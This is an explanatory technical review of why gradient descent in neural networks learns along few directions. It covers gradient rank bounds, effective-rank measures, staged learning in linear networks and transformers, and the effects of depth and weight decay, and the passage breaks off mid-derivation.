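# Low-rank learning in gradient descent and the average gradient outer product

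## What can be low-rank in a neural network

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent trains the network by making many small corrections to the weights to reduce its error on example data. Even with billions of weights, gradient descent often changes them mainly along a few directions, and the trained network then responds to only a few directions of its input. Low rank is the mathematical term for being limited to a few directions. Low-rank learning may help explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still predict well on new data, and some training methods rely on it to use fewer computing resources. It can also be a drawback, since a network that responds to a few directions does not use the others, which may be just as informative. The average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix built from the gradients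 of a model's output with respect to its input, records the directions to which the model responds.

### Layers, gradient steps and rank

A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, and usually passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the nonlinear functions, the network is a deep linear network, whose matrices multiply out to a single matrix. It can compute only what one matrix can, but its training is still complicated enough to be interesting and simple enough to analyse. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* that the theory of how low-rank structure emerges is almost entirely about this linear case. The evidence for ordinary networks is mostly experimental.

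Training starts from random weights. A loss function scores the network's errors, and the gradient of the loss with respect to W is a matrix of the same shape as W, in which each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that one weight rises. A training step moves W against the gradient:

W_new = W − η ∇L_B(W)

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number, and B is a minibatch, a small subset of the training data. Using a minibatch reduces the computation per step but adds some noise. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) notes that almost all modern training methods are variants of it.

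To count directions one needs the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the input, a fixed weighted combination of the input's coordinates, and each u is a direction in the output. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The layer multiplies the input's component along v by the singular value σ and outputs the result along u. The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values. A rank-one matrix discards everything about x except its component along a single direction.

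Keeping only the k largest singular values gives the best approximation of rank k, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the singular values left out. For example, a matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 1 has rank three, but a matrix of rank one approximates it with a squared error of 2 out of a total of 102. In this literature, "low-rank" nearly always means approximately low-rank in this sense.

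### Rich and lazy training, and simplicity bias

Whether a network forms new features depends largely on how far its weights move during training. A feature is a direction in the input, or a function of it, that the network can use to predict. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) introduced the term lazy training for the case in which a model behaves like its linearisation around the starting weights. In a very wide network, each weight can stay almost where it began, because many tiny shifts add up to a large change in the output. The network then fits the data with the features its random starting weights provided. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough for the network to form new features from the data.

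The same network can learn in either regime, depending on how its output is scaled. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduce an experiment in which a "student" network of 200 ReLU units learns to imitate a "teacher" network of three units. When the student's output is multiplied by 0.1, its weights grow and gather around the three teacher directions. When the output is multiplied by 30, the weights barely move, although the loss still falls. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed that the size of the starting weights also controls the transition between the regimes.

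Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest features that fit the data, even when others are as predictive. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reported an extreme form of this bias on data sets with one simple feature and several complex ones, each sufficient for perfect classification. Randomising the complex features left the networks' accuracy perfect, but randomising the simple feature reduced it to chance.

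Some researchers use "simplicity bias" to describe the order of learning. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) use it to mean that networks learn increasingly complex solutions during training. For linear networks, "simple" there means low rank. The two usages are compatible, but a network that learns simple things first may go on to learn the rest. The amount of data also matters. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict that a learner moves from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, once the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity. They found that neural networks followed this course on a partly synthetic benchmark.

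*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) precisely defines low-dimensional simplicity bias (LD-SB). A network has LD-SB when its output depends almost entirely on the part of the input in a low-dimensional subspace, while a separate model trained on the rest of the input also predicts the labels accurately. Without this second condition, a network that merely ignored useless directions would count as biased.

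### Five low-rank objects

Researchers have looked for low rank in many places. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, lists studies of weight matrices, of features, of the Jacobian (the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs) and of the Gram matrix (a table of similarities between examples). For the question of what gradient descent learns, five objects need keeping apart:

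- one gradient step, the matrix that a single update subtracts from W;
- the total change in a weight matrix, from the start of training to the end, whose few directions form the update subspace;
- the trained matrix itself;
- the embeddings, meaning a layer's outputs on a set of data, stacked into a matrix;
- the function's dependence on its input, which is low-dimensional if the output changes only when the input moves within a small subspace.

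Low-rank steps can add up to a total weight change of higher rank. For example, if one step changes only the top-left entry of a 2×2 matrix and the next changes only the bottom-right entry, each step has rank one, but their sum has rank two. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, proved for a class of two-layer networks that two rank-one terms dominate the gradient with respect to the input weights. This result is about single steps, and it carries over to the total change only if successive steps keep to much the same directions.

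A low-rank change to a matrix does not necessarily make the matrix low-rank. Adding a rank-one matrix to the 100×100 identity matrix, for example, generally leaves the rank at 100. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way of adapting a large model to a new task, freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank addition to them. Balzano and colleagues note that the sum may well have full rank. Conversely, a high-rank change can produce a low-rank matrix. If training starts at the 100×100 identity matrix and ends at a rank-one matrix, the total change has rank at least 99. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, can have roughly this effect by erasing the random starting values.

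The rank of the embeddings depends on the data as well as the weights. If all the inputs lie on one line, the products Wx lie on one line too, whatever the rank of W. Nonlinear functions can raise the rank of the embeddings above that of the weights. For example, if W has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), its rank is one, but the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give the ReLU outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which together have rank two. Huh et al. (2023), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, observe that rank is not defined for a nonlinear network as a whole, so they measured the embeddings instead. They treat the ranks of the embeddings and the weights as equivalent only in linear networks, and even there the data must vary in enough directions.

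The function a network computes can also be low-rank, in the sense that its output depends on only a few input directions. In an ordinary layered network, a first-layer matrix of rank k guarantees that the output depends on at most k input directions, because the later layers receive the input only through that matrix. The converse is false. A first layer equal to the identity has full rank, but if the next layer uses only the first coordinate, the network depends on one direction. Morwani and colleagues found something similar in practice. They trained small networks in the lazy regime on image features from a larger, frozen network, and the rank of the first-layer weights stayed high throughout training. But on a two-class image task, a single input direction nearly determined the output. When they kept each example's component along that direction and took everything else from another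 example, accuracy on the original labels fell only from 92.75 to 90.07 per cent.

### The path of all the parameters

A sixth claim concerns a different space from the others, in which all the weights of all the layers form one long vector. The claim is that the path of this vector during training stays close to a subspace of a few dimensions. A direction in this space is a pattern of simultaneous changes to every weight in the network, so the dimension of the path doesn't determine the rank of any weight matrix. For example, if a weight matrix moves in a straight line from zero to the identity, its path has one dimension but its total change has full rank. A matrix can also have rank one at every moment while its output direction u moves through all the available dimensions.

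*Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) gave early evidence that neural networks can be trained in a low-dimensional subspace. It extracted a 15-dimensional subspace from 30 epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training, then successfully trained a small image classifier, ResNet8, inside it. Because the subspace came from an earlier training run, the result does not show that the 15 directions could have been chosen in advance.

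In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) measured both the training path and the changes in individual weight matrices for small transformers. The transformers were trained on three arithmetic tasks modulo 97, in fifteen combinations of size and weight decay. Projecting the total weight change onto between two and six directions of the path kept 95 per cent of the original accuracy, though a few combinations needed more than 30 directions to keep 99 per cent. Within individual matrices, it took roughly half of the available directions to account for 90 per cent of the change's squared size. When Xu kept only the 64 largest components of every matrix's change, accuracy ranged from 3 to 87 per cent. Although these are toy tasks, they show that a path of a few dimensions can coexist with weight changes that are far from low-rank.

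A sparse matrix need not have low rank. The identity matrix, for example, is mostly zeros but has full rank. A matrix can also have low rank without being sparse, as a matrix filled with ones does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning often leaves more than 70 per cent of a language model's weights unchanged, yet the update matrices have nearly full rank.

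### Effective rank

Exact rank is nearly useless for trained networks, because noise makes almost every singular value slightly different from zero. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) proposed a continuous substitute. Each singular value is divided by the sum of them all, giving values p that add up to one like probabilities. The effective rank is the exponential of their Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, with natural logarithms. It lies between one and the exact rank, and equals the exact rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. One can read it as the number of equally strong directions that would give the same entropy.

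Later authors use "effective rank" for modified versions of this measure. Huh and colleagues use the entropy without the exponential, so an effective rank of 2 on their scale corresponds to about 7.4 equal directions. Morwani and colleagues keep the exponential but square the singular values before normalising them, which gives the large ones more weight.

For the singular values 10, 1 and 1 used earlier, the shares are 10/12, 1/12 and 1/12. Their entropy is 0.57, and its exponential is 1.76. If the values are squared first, the shares become 100/102, 1/102 and 1/102, and the exponential of the entropy falls to 1.12. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) lists several other measures, including the stable rank, which divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026)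 counts the directions needed to reach a chosen share of the sum of the squared singular values. Because the choice of share is arbitrary, it also uses the entropy and stable ranks.

| Measure | Value for 10, 1, 1 |
|---|---|
| Exact rank | 3 |
| Entropy of the shares (Huh and colleagues) | 0.57 |
| Exponential of that entropy (Roy and Vetterli) | 1.76 |
| Exponential of the entropy of the squared shares (Morwani and colleagues) | 1.12 |
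| Stable rank | 1.02 |
| Directions holding 90% of the squared total | 1 |
| Directions holding 99% of the squared total | 2 |

Effective rank also depends on which matrix it is computed from. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) distinguishes effective ranks computed from a matrix A from those computed from AᵀA, whose singular values are the squares of A's. The distinction matters because Huh and colleagues apply their formula to a Gram matrix of cosine similarities between embeddings. If the Gram matrix used dot products instead, embeddings with singular values 10, 1 and 1 would give it singular values 100, 1 and 1, and an entropy of 0.11, the logarithm of 1.12. The two 2023 formulas can therefore disagree when applied to the same matrix, but agree, up to a logarithm, when each is applied to the matrix it was meant for. Effective ranks from different papers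 can be compared only after checking which formula and matrix each paper used.

Even a well-specified effective rank measures only the sizes of a matrix's pieces, and small pieces can affect a network's performance. In Xu's transformers, the 50 largest pieces of the change in each weight matrix held about 88 per cent of the change's squared size, but networks rebuilt from only those pieces performed at chance.

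Two networks can have the same effective rank but respond to different aspects of their input, such as the shape of an animal in one and the background behind it in the other. So if learning uses few directions, we need to know which ones they are and what it leaves out, as well as how many there are.

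## Why gradient steps stay in a few directions

A gradient step usually has a far lower rank than the maximum possible for the weight matrix it changes. Part of the reason is algebraic and applies to any data. The rest depends on the data, the activation function (the nonlinear function between layers) and the starting weights.

### The rank of one step

With the rest of the network held fixed, a layer with weights W maps its input h to z = Wh, and the later layers compute a prediction from z. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) describes a layer this way, and notes that networks with residual connections, self-attention or pooling have similar descriptions.

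For a single training example, let δ be the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of z. This is the backward signal, so called because the training algorithm computes it from the output back towards the input. Raising the weight W_ij by a small amount raises z_i by h_j times that amount, so the derivative of the loss with respect to W_ij is δ_i h_j. The whole gradient is therefore an outer product, a column multiplied by a row:

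∇_W ℓ = δhᵀ

For example, if δ = (2, −1) and h = (3, 0, 1), the gradient has the rows (6, 0, 2) and (−3, 0, −1). The second row is −½ times the first, so the rank is one. The rank is also one for a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs. One training example can change the layer's response only along the direction of h, the input the layer received.

The gradient on a batch of B examples is the average of B outer products, so its rank is at most B. A step on 32 examples therefore changes a 1,000×1,000 matrix along at most 32 directions. This bound assumes that each example passes through W only once. But a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, applies the same matrix to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and each use contributes its own outer product. Eight texts of 1,000 tokens contribute up to 8,000 outer products, more than the width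 of many layers, so the bound may not limit the rank at all. The bound also applies only to the gradient of the loss. Weight decay adds a multiple of W to the step, and W may have full rank.

The number of outputs gives a second bound, which is exact in linear networks. Suppose a network computes W₂W₁x, has K outputs and trains on the squared error. The backward signal that reaches the first layer is W₂ᵀ(W₂W₁x − y), where y is the correct output. Since W₂ᵀ has only K columns, the backward signals of all the examples are combinations of the same K vectors. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the correct outputs as the columns of Y, the gradient summed over the examples is

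∇_W₁ L = W₂ᵀ(W₂W₁X − Y)Xᵀ

The gradient of a linear model with K outputs has rank at most K, whatever the batch size. The same holds for every layer of a deeper linear network, because each layer's gradient contains the same K-row matrix of errors as a factor. For a linear classifier with ten classes, each gradient step therefore has rank at most ten, even on a batch of a million images. This bound doesn't help for a language model, which has one output for every token in its vocabulary. There are typically tens of thousands of tokens, more than the width of the model's layers, and that width already limits the rank.

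### What nonlinear functions change

In a network with an activation function φ, the backward signal to each unit also contains the slope of φ at that unit's current input. The gradient becomes

∇_W₁ L = [W₂ᵀ(W₂φ(W₁X) − Y) ⊙ φ′(W₁X)]Xᵀ

where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. If all the slopes are equal, the bound of K survives. If they vary both from unit to unit and from example to example, the entrywise multiplication can raise the rank.

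Two ReLU units are enough to break the bound. Suppose their input weights are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and a single output adds the two units together. The input (1, 0) activates only the first unit, and (0, 1) activates only the second. If the errors on these two examples are nonzero values r₁ and r₂, the gradient is a diagonal matrix with entries r₁ and r₂, so it has rank two even though the network has one output. Without the ReLUs, each example would contribute equally to both rows of the gradient, so the rows would be identical.

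Sonthalia and colleagues worked out how much of the gradient stays low-rank in spite of this. They study two-layer networks with one output, and split each unit's slope into its average over the data and the deviations from that average. The average part behaves as it would in a linear network, so it has rank one. The deviations could in principle have any rank. But the data in their model have one dominant direction q, the "data spike", along which the inputs can vary much more than in the rest of the space. The part of the inputs that lies along q can contribute only changes in the direction q, so that part of the gradient has rank one too. Up to constants, the result is

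G = (a ⊙ μ)(Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ)ᵀ + wqᵀ + E

Here a contains the output weights, μ contains the average slopes, and rᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output on example xᵢ. For the squared error, rᵢ is the error itself. The vector w contains the effect of the slope deviations on each unit. The remainder E comes from the deviations combined with the rest of the data, and the theorem gives conditions under which E is small when the numbers of examples, inputs and units are large.

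The first term moves the weights towards the inputs on which the network errs, so it depends on the task. The second moves them along the direction in which the data vary most, even if that direction is unrelated to the labels. Which term matters depends on the size of the spike. Let n be the number of examples and n^ν the standard deviation along q. For ν below 1/4, the first term dominates and the gradient is close to rank one. Between 1/4 and 1/2, both terms can be large, giving rank two. From 1/2 upwards, the gradient can be close to rank one again, but along q. With 750 examples, as in most of the paper's simulations, the two thresholds correspond to standard deviations of about 5 and 27. These figures are only a rough guide because the theorem describes a limit.

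The activation function also matters. The slope of a ReLU jumps between zero and one, so its deviations are larger than those of a smooth function and can outweigh the task-dependent term. Regularisation can also change which term dominates. Strong weight decay suppresses both terms, while random noise added to the inputs suppresses the spike term and a penalty on the output's sensitivity to the first-layer weights suppresses the task-dependent term. Sonthalia and colleagues also saw these effects on real images. On MNIST's handwritten digits they estimated ν at 0.78, which predicts a gradient along the spike, and adding strong noise weakened the spike term and strengthened the task-dependent term. On features that a pretrained network had extracted from the small photographs in CIFAR-10, they estimated ν at 0.36 and found that the task-dependent term dominated until they added the sensitivity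 penalty.

### Why later steps reuse the same directions

Even rank-one steps would eventually fill a matrix if each went in a new direction. In a linear network they don't, and a simplified case shows why. Freeze the second layer, train on all the data at once, and whiten the inputs, which means transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally large (XXᵀ = I). The gradient then simplifies to

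∇_W₁ L = W₂ᵀ(W₂W₁ − YXᵀ)

Every row of this matrix is a combination of the K rows of YXᵀ, which measure how the outputs correlate with the inputs, and the K rows of W₂W₁, the network's current input-output map. The first step adds only such combinations to W₁. The rows of W₂W₁ are then still combinations of the same 2K starting rows, so no later step adds anything outside their span. Training therefore changes W₁ in at most 2K input directions, which are fixed by the data and the starting weights before the first step.

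Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, proved a result of this kind for linear networks of any depth with all layers training. Their theorem also assumes whitened data, as well as layers of equal width (except the last) and starting matrices that are orthogonal up to a small factor ε. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without stretching some directions more than others, so the directions that one layer leaves alone line up with those that the next layer leaves alone. Under these assumptions there are fixed rotations U and V for each layer such that, at every step t,

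W(t) = U [ W̃(t) 0 ; 0 ρ(t)I ] Vᵀ

All the learning happens in the block W̃, which has size 2K×2K. In every other direction, the layer only multiplies by ρ, which starts at ε. If the network has few outputs and no weight decay, ρ stays at exactly ε in every layer but the last. The theorem also covers networks with as many outputs as inputs, provided that YXᵀ has a low rank r. The learning block then has size 2r×2r, and each step shrinks ρ by the learning rate times ρ^(2L−1), where L is the number of layers. For three layers and ρ = 0.1, that is 0.00001 times the learning rate. In an experiment by Yaras and colleagues with 30×30 matrices and r = 3, learning stayed within six directions, and the other 24 kept their original singular vectors.

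Because ε sets the size of everything outside the block, initializing with a very small ε makes the trained matrices themselves nearly low-rank. With a larger ε, the update subspace is just as small, but the matrices keep their full rank.

Nonlinear networks have no such exact guarantee. The gradient's direction can drift as the errors change, by an amount that depends partly on the scale of the output. Sonthalia and colleagues compared two common scalings of a network with m hidden units. When they divided the output by m, which favours feature learning, the leading direction of the gradient stayed stable through training. With this scaling, the output starts close to zero, so the errors at first depend almost entirely on the labels, which don't change. When they divided by √m, the scaling associated with lazy training, the leading direction changed a lot. In another simulation, with a medium-sized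 data spike, the gradient switched during training from the task-dependent direction to the spike. The loss still fell smoothly, so one can't tell from a loss curve whether the steps still point the same way.

### Smooth networks and ReLU networks

The closest nonlinear counterpart of the fixed subspace comes from Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, revised in November 2026. (This is a different Xu from the author of *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*.) An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is the ordinary layered network described so far. The authors rotate the first-layer weights in the same way and obtain four blocks. If the layer is square, with d inputs and d units, the first block has size 2K×2K. The other three are no longer exactly still, but the theorem limits how far they can move in one step. With p = d − 2K and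 η the learning rate, the change in each, divided by √p, is at most a constant times

η √(σ₁²A²/p + σ²_K+1)

Here σ₁ and σ_K+1 are the largest and the (K+1)th singular values of the current gradient, and A measures how far its K leading directions have turned since the start of training. The remainder barely changes at each step as long as the gradient is close to rank K and either its leading directions have barely turned or it has become small. Even small changes can add up over thousands of steps, so to estimate the total change during training, Xu and colleagues have to assume that the gradient shrinks geometrically. They observed this in their experiments but did not prove it.

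The theorem also assumes that the data are whitened and that K is less than half the number of inputs. The network has two layers, with the second frozen, and is trained by full-batch gradient descent on the squared error. The first layer starts as a small multiple of a matrix with orthonormal columns, and the activation function's slope must change gradually.

In simulations that met these conditions, with 64 inputs, 72 hidden units and four outputs, almost all of the change occurred in the 16×8 active block, which held less than 3 per cent of the rotated matrix's entries. Training the second layer as well gave nearly the same result, so freezing it seems to simplify the proof rather than cause the change to concentrate in this block.

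The low-rank result depends on the activation function φ being smooth. When the weights are small, every unit's input is close to zero, where a smooth function has an almost constant slope. The entrywise factor φ′(W₁X) is then almost constant, and the gradient is close to that of a linear network, which has rank K, with a correction proportional to ε. The slope of a ReLU depends only on the sign of its input, so scaling down the weights leaves every slope unchanged and the correction doesn't shrink. Xu and colleagues checked this by computing the first gradient for ε between 0.001 and 0.1. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the singular values beyond the Kth shrank in proportion to ε. With ReLU, they stayed the same and were similar in size to the leading ones.

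The difference persists during training. In one experiment, six four-layer networks were trained on artificial data with 32 inputs and four classes. The measurements tracked the 24 singular directions in the middle of each weight matrix's spectrum, which would not change if updates stayed in a fixed 2K-dimensional subspace. In the first layer of the network with ELU, another smooth function, these directions turned very slowly. In the ReLU network they turned noticeably faster, and their singular values moved further from their initial values. Two other smooth functions behaved like ELU, and two variants of ReLU behaved like ReLU. These networks started from orthogonal matrices of scale one, so the contrast does not depend on a very small initialization, although the explanation above does.

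Xu and colleagues then dropped several assumptions. They trained four-layer networks with smooth activations on unwhitened data, in small batches and with a standard classification loss. They used SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients; Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately; and Muon, which makes the singular values of each matrix's step nearly equal. The predicted block still accounted for most of the change with all three optimisers, but for less of it with Adam and Muon than with SGD. This difference is to be expected, because rescaling entries one by one can raise the rank of a matrix, and equalising the singular values enlarges the weak directions.

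If the update subspace contains what the network needs to learn, a network confined to it from the start should do as well as the full one. The starting weights and the first gradient determine the subspace, so one can compute it before training. Xu and colleagues built such networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images with ten classes, using an inner width of 20 instead of 784. Their test accuracy closely followed that of the full network. Networks of the same size confined to a random subspace got stuck at a much worse solution, so it matters which 2K directions the network has. On CIFAR-10, they replaced the final layers of a larger image network in the same way. The result nearly matched the full version when the whole network was trained, but fell 5 to 10 percentage points short when only the final layers were, so 2K directions are sometimes too few.

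None of this shows that gradient steps stay in a fixed small subspace in larger networks or other architectures. The small transformers in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* are a counterexample, since their weight matrices changed along roughly half of the available directions. One likely reason is that arithmetic modulo 97 has 97 possible answers, so 2K is 194, which is not small for a transformer of that size.

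### Why directions come one after another

A network that learns along a few directions may learn them at different times. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the two-layer linear case under gradient flow. With whitened inputs, the matrix YXᵀ contains everything the network can learn about the task. Its singular value decomposition gives pairs of input and output directions, and the singular value s of each pair is its strength. If the starting weights line up with these pairs, the network learns each pair independently of the others.

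Take one pair, and let b and c be the weights that the first and second layers give it. The network's response along the pair is the product a = bc, and the target is s. Gradient flow changes each weight in proportion to the other one:

b′ = c(s − a), c′ = b(s − a)

If the two weights start equal they stay equal, and the product obeys

a′ = 2a(s − a)

The factor s − a is the remaining error, which also appears when a single layer learns. The extra factor a comes from having two layers, since a weight in one layer has little effect while its partner in the other is small. Learning is therefore slow at first, speeds up as both weights grow, and slows down again near the target. The exact solution, with starting value a₀, is

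a(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

Consider two directions with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at 0.001.

| Time | Strong direction (target 4) | Weak direction (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.708 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 3.998 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 4.000 | 0.288 |
| 4 | 4.000 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 4.000 | 0.957 |

At time 2 the network has nearly finished learning the strong direction and has barely begun learning the weak one. The effective rank of the matrix W₂W₁, by Roy and Vetterli's measure, is 1.07 at this point and later rises to 1.65. Stopping training here would leave a network of nearly rank one, although the task has rank two and the network could represent it fully.

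While a is small, it grows roughly like a₀e^(2st), so at any given time a direction four times as strong has an exponent four times as large. The strong direction reaches half its target at time 1.04 and the weak one at 3.45. A smaller starting value separates them further. If both start at 0.000001, the weak direction is still below 0.0001 when the strong one reaches half its target. Starting both at 0.5 removes most of the separation, and the weak direction reaches 0.88 by time 1.

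The formula assumes special starting weights, but Saxe and colleagues found that it also closely approximated simulations of linear networks that began from small random weights. It reasonably approximated a network with tanh units on the same task too, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

Zhang and colleagues explain the stages using saddle points, where the gradient is zero although the loss can still fall in some directions. One saddle is the point where all weights are zero. A network that starts nearby stays near it while the strongest direction grows exponentially, then quickly learns that direction and approaches a second saddle, the best rank-one solution. The process repeats with what remains of YXᵀ. Two directions of equal strength grow together, and if all strengths are equal, a linear network goes from rank zero to full rank in a single jump. Linear networks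 with large starting weights also learn in stages if those weights are nearly low-rank.

Their analysis also shows that simplified attention layers can learn in stages for another reason: the unit that happens to start with the largest weights grows fastest. In that case, equal strengths in the data shorten the plateaus but don't remove them. Networks with tanh units first develop rank-one weights because tanh is nearly linear around zero. Once the weights have grown, nothing keeps them at rank one, and later learning need not happen in stages.

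For deep ReLU networks, theory covers only the first stage. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study the direction in which such a network can escape fastest from very small initial weights. They prove that along this direction, the weight matrices of deeper layers are closer to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value is at least about ℓ^(1/4) times the next, ignoring constants. This is a weak guarantee, since at layer 16 the factor is only two. The first few layers may have a higher rank, and they construct a small data set for which the first matrix has rank two and all later ones have rank one. In a deep linear network, every layer would have rank one at this stage. They conjecture that ReLU networks then gain rank in stages, as linear networks do.

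*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) extends this analysis to transformers. A transformer's attention heads control which tokens in a text exchange information. In each head, the product of weight matrices W_K W_Qᵀ determines how strongly one token attends to another, and W_V W_Oᵀ determines what information it takes from that token. When both matrices in a product are small, neither can grow quickly until the other has, much as with b and c above. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that training then alternates between long plateaus and short bursts of learning. Each burst raises the rank of at most one of these products, in one head of one layer, by at most one.

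The proof assumes that all the attention matrices are diagonal, that they start very close to zero, and that only they are trained. It also requires gradient flow and smooth activations, and it excludes the usual classification loss, under which the weights may grow without limit. The diagonal assumption is the most restrictive because it fixes the possible directions in advance as the coordinate axes, and the rank of each matrix is then its number of nonzero entries. The theorem describes when the weight along each axis grows, but an ordinary transformer must also learn the directions.

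The paper therefore also reports experiments on ordinary transformers, trained on images and text with full matrices, the Adam optimiser and standard starting weights. The experiments measured the total change in the two products, because the random starting weights already have high rank. The stable rank of this change rose gradually during training and ended low compared with that of the starting weights. It grew less on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. In the CIFAR-10 model, it grew incrementally at every size of starting weights tested, and smaller starting weights gave a lower final rank, as the theory predicts.

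## How depth, weight decay and noise lower the rank of trained networks

Weight matrices start out random and full-rank, so low-rank steps alone do not make them low-rank. Yet their effective rank often falls during training. *Rank Minimization, Alignment and Weight Decay in Neural Networks* tracked the singular values of networks for images, speech and text, and found that the large ones grew much faster than the rest. Depth, weight decay and the noise of small batches can all lower the rank, and gradient descent causes only part of the decline.

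### Depth

A deep ReLU network can fail at a task that a single matrix would solve. Huh and colleagues multiplied random inputs by a matrix of rank 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64, and trained ReLU networks of different depths to reproduce the results. Shallow networks reached zero training loss. Deeper networks got stuck at a higher loss, especially when the matrix had a high rank. Huh and colleagues tried many training settings, and none removed the effect. But very deep networks are hard to train for other reasons, so this experiment alone can't show that depth favours low rank.

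The evidence that depth lowers rank is cleaner in untrained networks. Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 random sets of weights for networks with 32 units per layer and 1 to 16 layers, and computed the effective rank of the embeddings of 256 random inputs. Adding layers lowered the effective rank in both linear and ReLU networks, with either normally or uniformly distributed weights.

In a linear network this happens because multiplying matrices exaggerates the differences between their singular values. Suppose every layer doubles one direction and leaves another unchanged. One layer has singular values 2 and 1, and an effective rank of 1.89 by Roy and Vetterli's measure. The product of four layers has singular values 16 and 1, and an effective rank of 1.25. The directions that random matrices stretch most don't align like this, but Huh and colleagues prove that the effective rank of their product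 still falls with each added layer, in the limit of very wide layers with normally distributed weights.

When gradient descent reduced the training error to zero, the effective rank moved towards that of the task, but deeper networks still ended up with a lower rank. Networks with four or eight layers predicted new data best, which suggests that greater depth can lower the rank too far. The starting weights don't fully explain the lower rank of deeper networks. Huh and colleagues gave shallow linear networks starting weights with the same low-rank distribution as a 32-layer network, and the shallow networks still converged to a higher rank. At the greatest depths, however, some training error remained even after a thorough search for better settings, so incomplete learning may account for some of the low rank there, as in the earlier example with strengths 4 and 1.

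To test whether gradient descent caused the low rank, Huh and colleagues trained linear networks of one to eight layers with other methods, including L-BFGS, which uses the curvature of the loss; CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that uses no gradients; and random search, which drew 100,000 random networks and kept the best. Deeper networks had a lower effective rank under every method. The CMA-ES result is the most informative because CMA-ES reached zero training error without gradients. Random search did not reach zero training error, and the networks it chose from already had a lower rank at greater depth.

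Huh and colleagues conclude that the bias toward low-rank embeddings comes from the parameterisation, meaning the way a network builds its function out of layers of weights. They conjecture that in a deeper network a larger share of all possible weight settings produces low-rank embeddings, so almost any search is likely to find one. If so, finding low-rank embeddings in a deep network is not evidence that gradient descent caused them. The conjecture is compatible with the results on low-rank gradient steps, and Huh and colleagues expect the two kinds of bias to complement each other. The staged learning described earlier also depends on having more than one layer. But the comparison of training methods covered only linear networks, so it doesn't show how much gradient descent contributes in nonlinear ones.

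Replacing each linear layer with a product of several matrices adds depth without changing what a network can compute. Huh and colleagues did this to image classifiers, using four matrices per layer for CIFAR and two for ImageNet.

| Network and data | Original accuracy (%) | With extra linear layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| Six-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 57.0 | 63.5 |
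| AlexNet (8 layers), ImageNet | 57.3 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-10, ImageNet | 62.8 | 63.7 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 67.3 | 67.7 |

The gain on ImageNet shrank as the original network got deeper, and the extra matrices no longer helped once it had 34 or more layers. Lower rank may not be the main reason for the gains. When Huh and colleagues penalised effective rank directly, accuracy stayed at 86.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and rose only to 57.2 per cent on CIFAR-100.

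### Weight decay and small batches

Weight decay can lower the rank of the weight matrices by erasing the starting weights. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, combined this with the low rank of minibatch gradients. If G_t is the gradient on a batch of B examples and λ is the strength of the decay, one training step is

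W_{t+1} = (1 − 2ηλ)W_t − ηG_t

The factor 2 comes from differentiating the penalty λ‖W‖². Applying the formula n times gives

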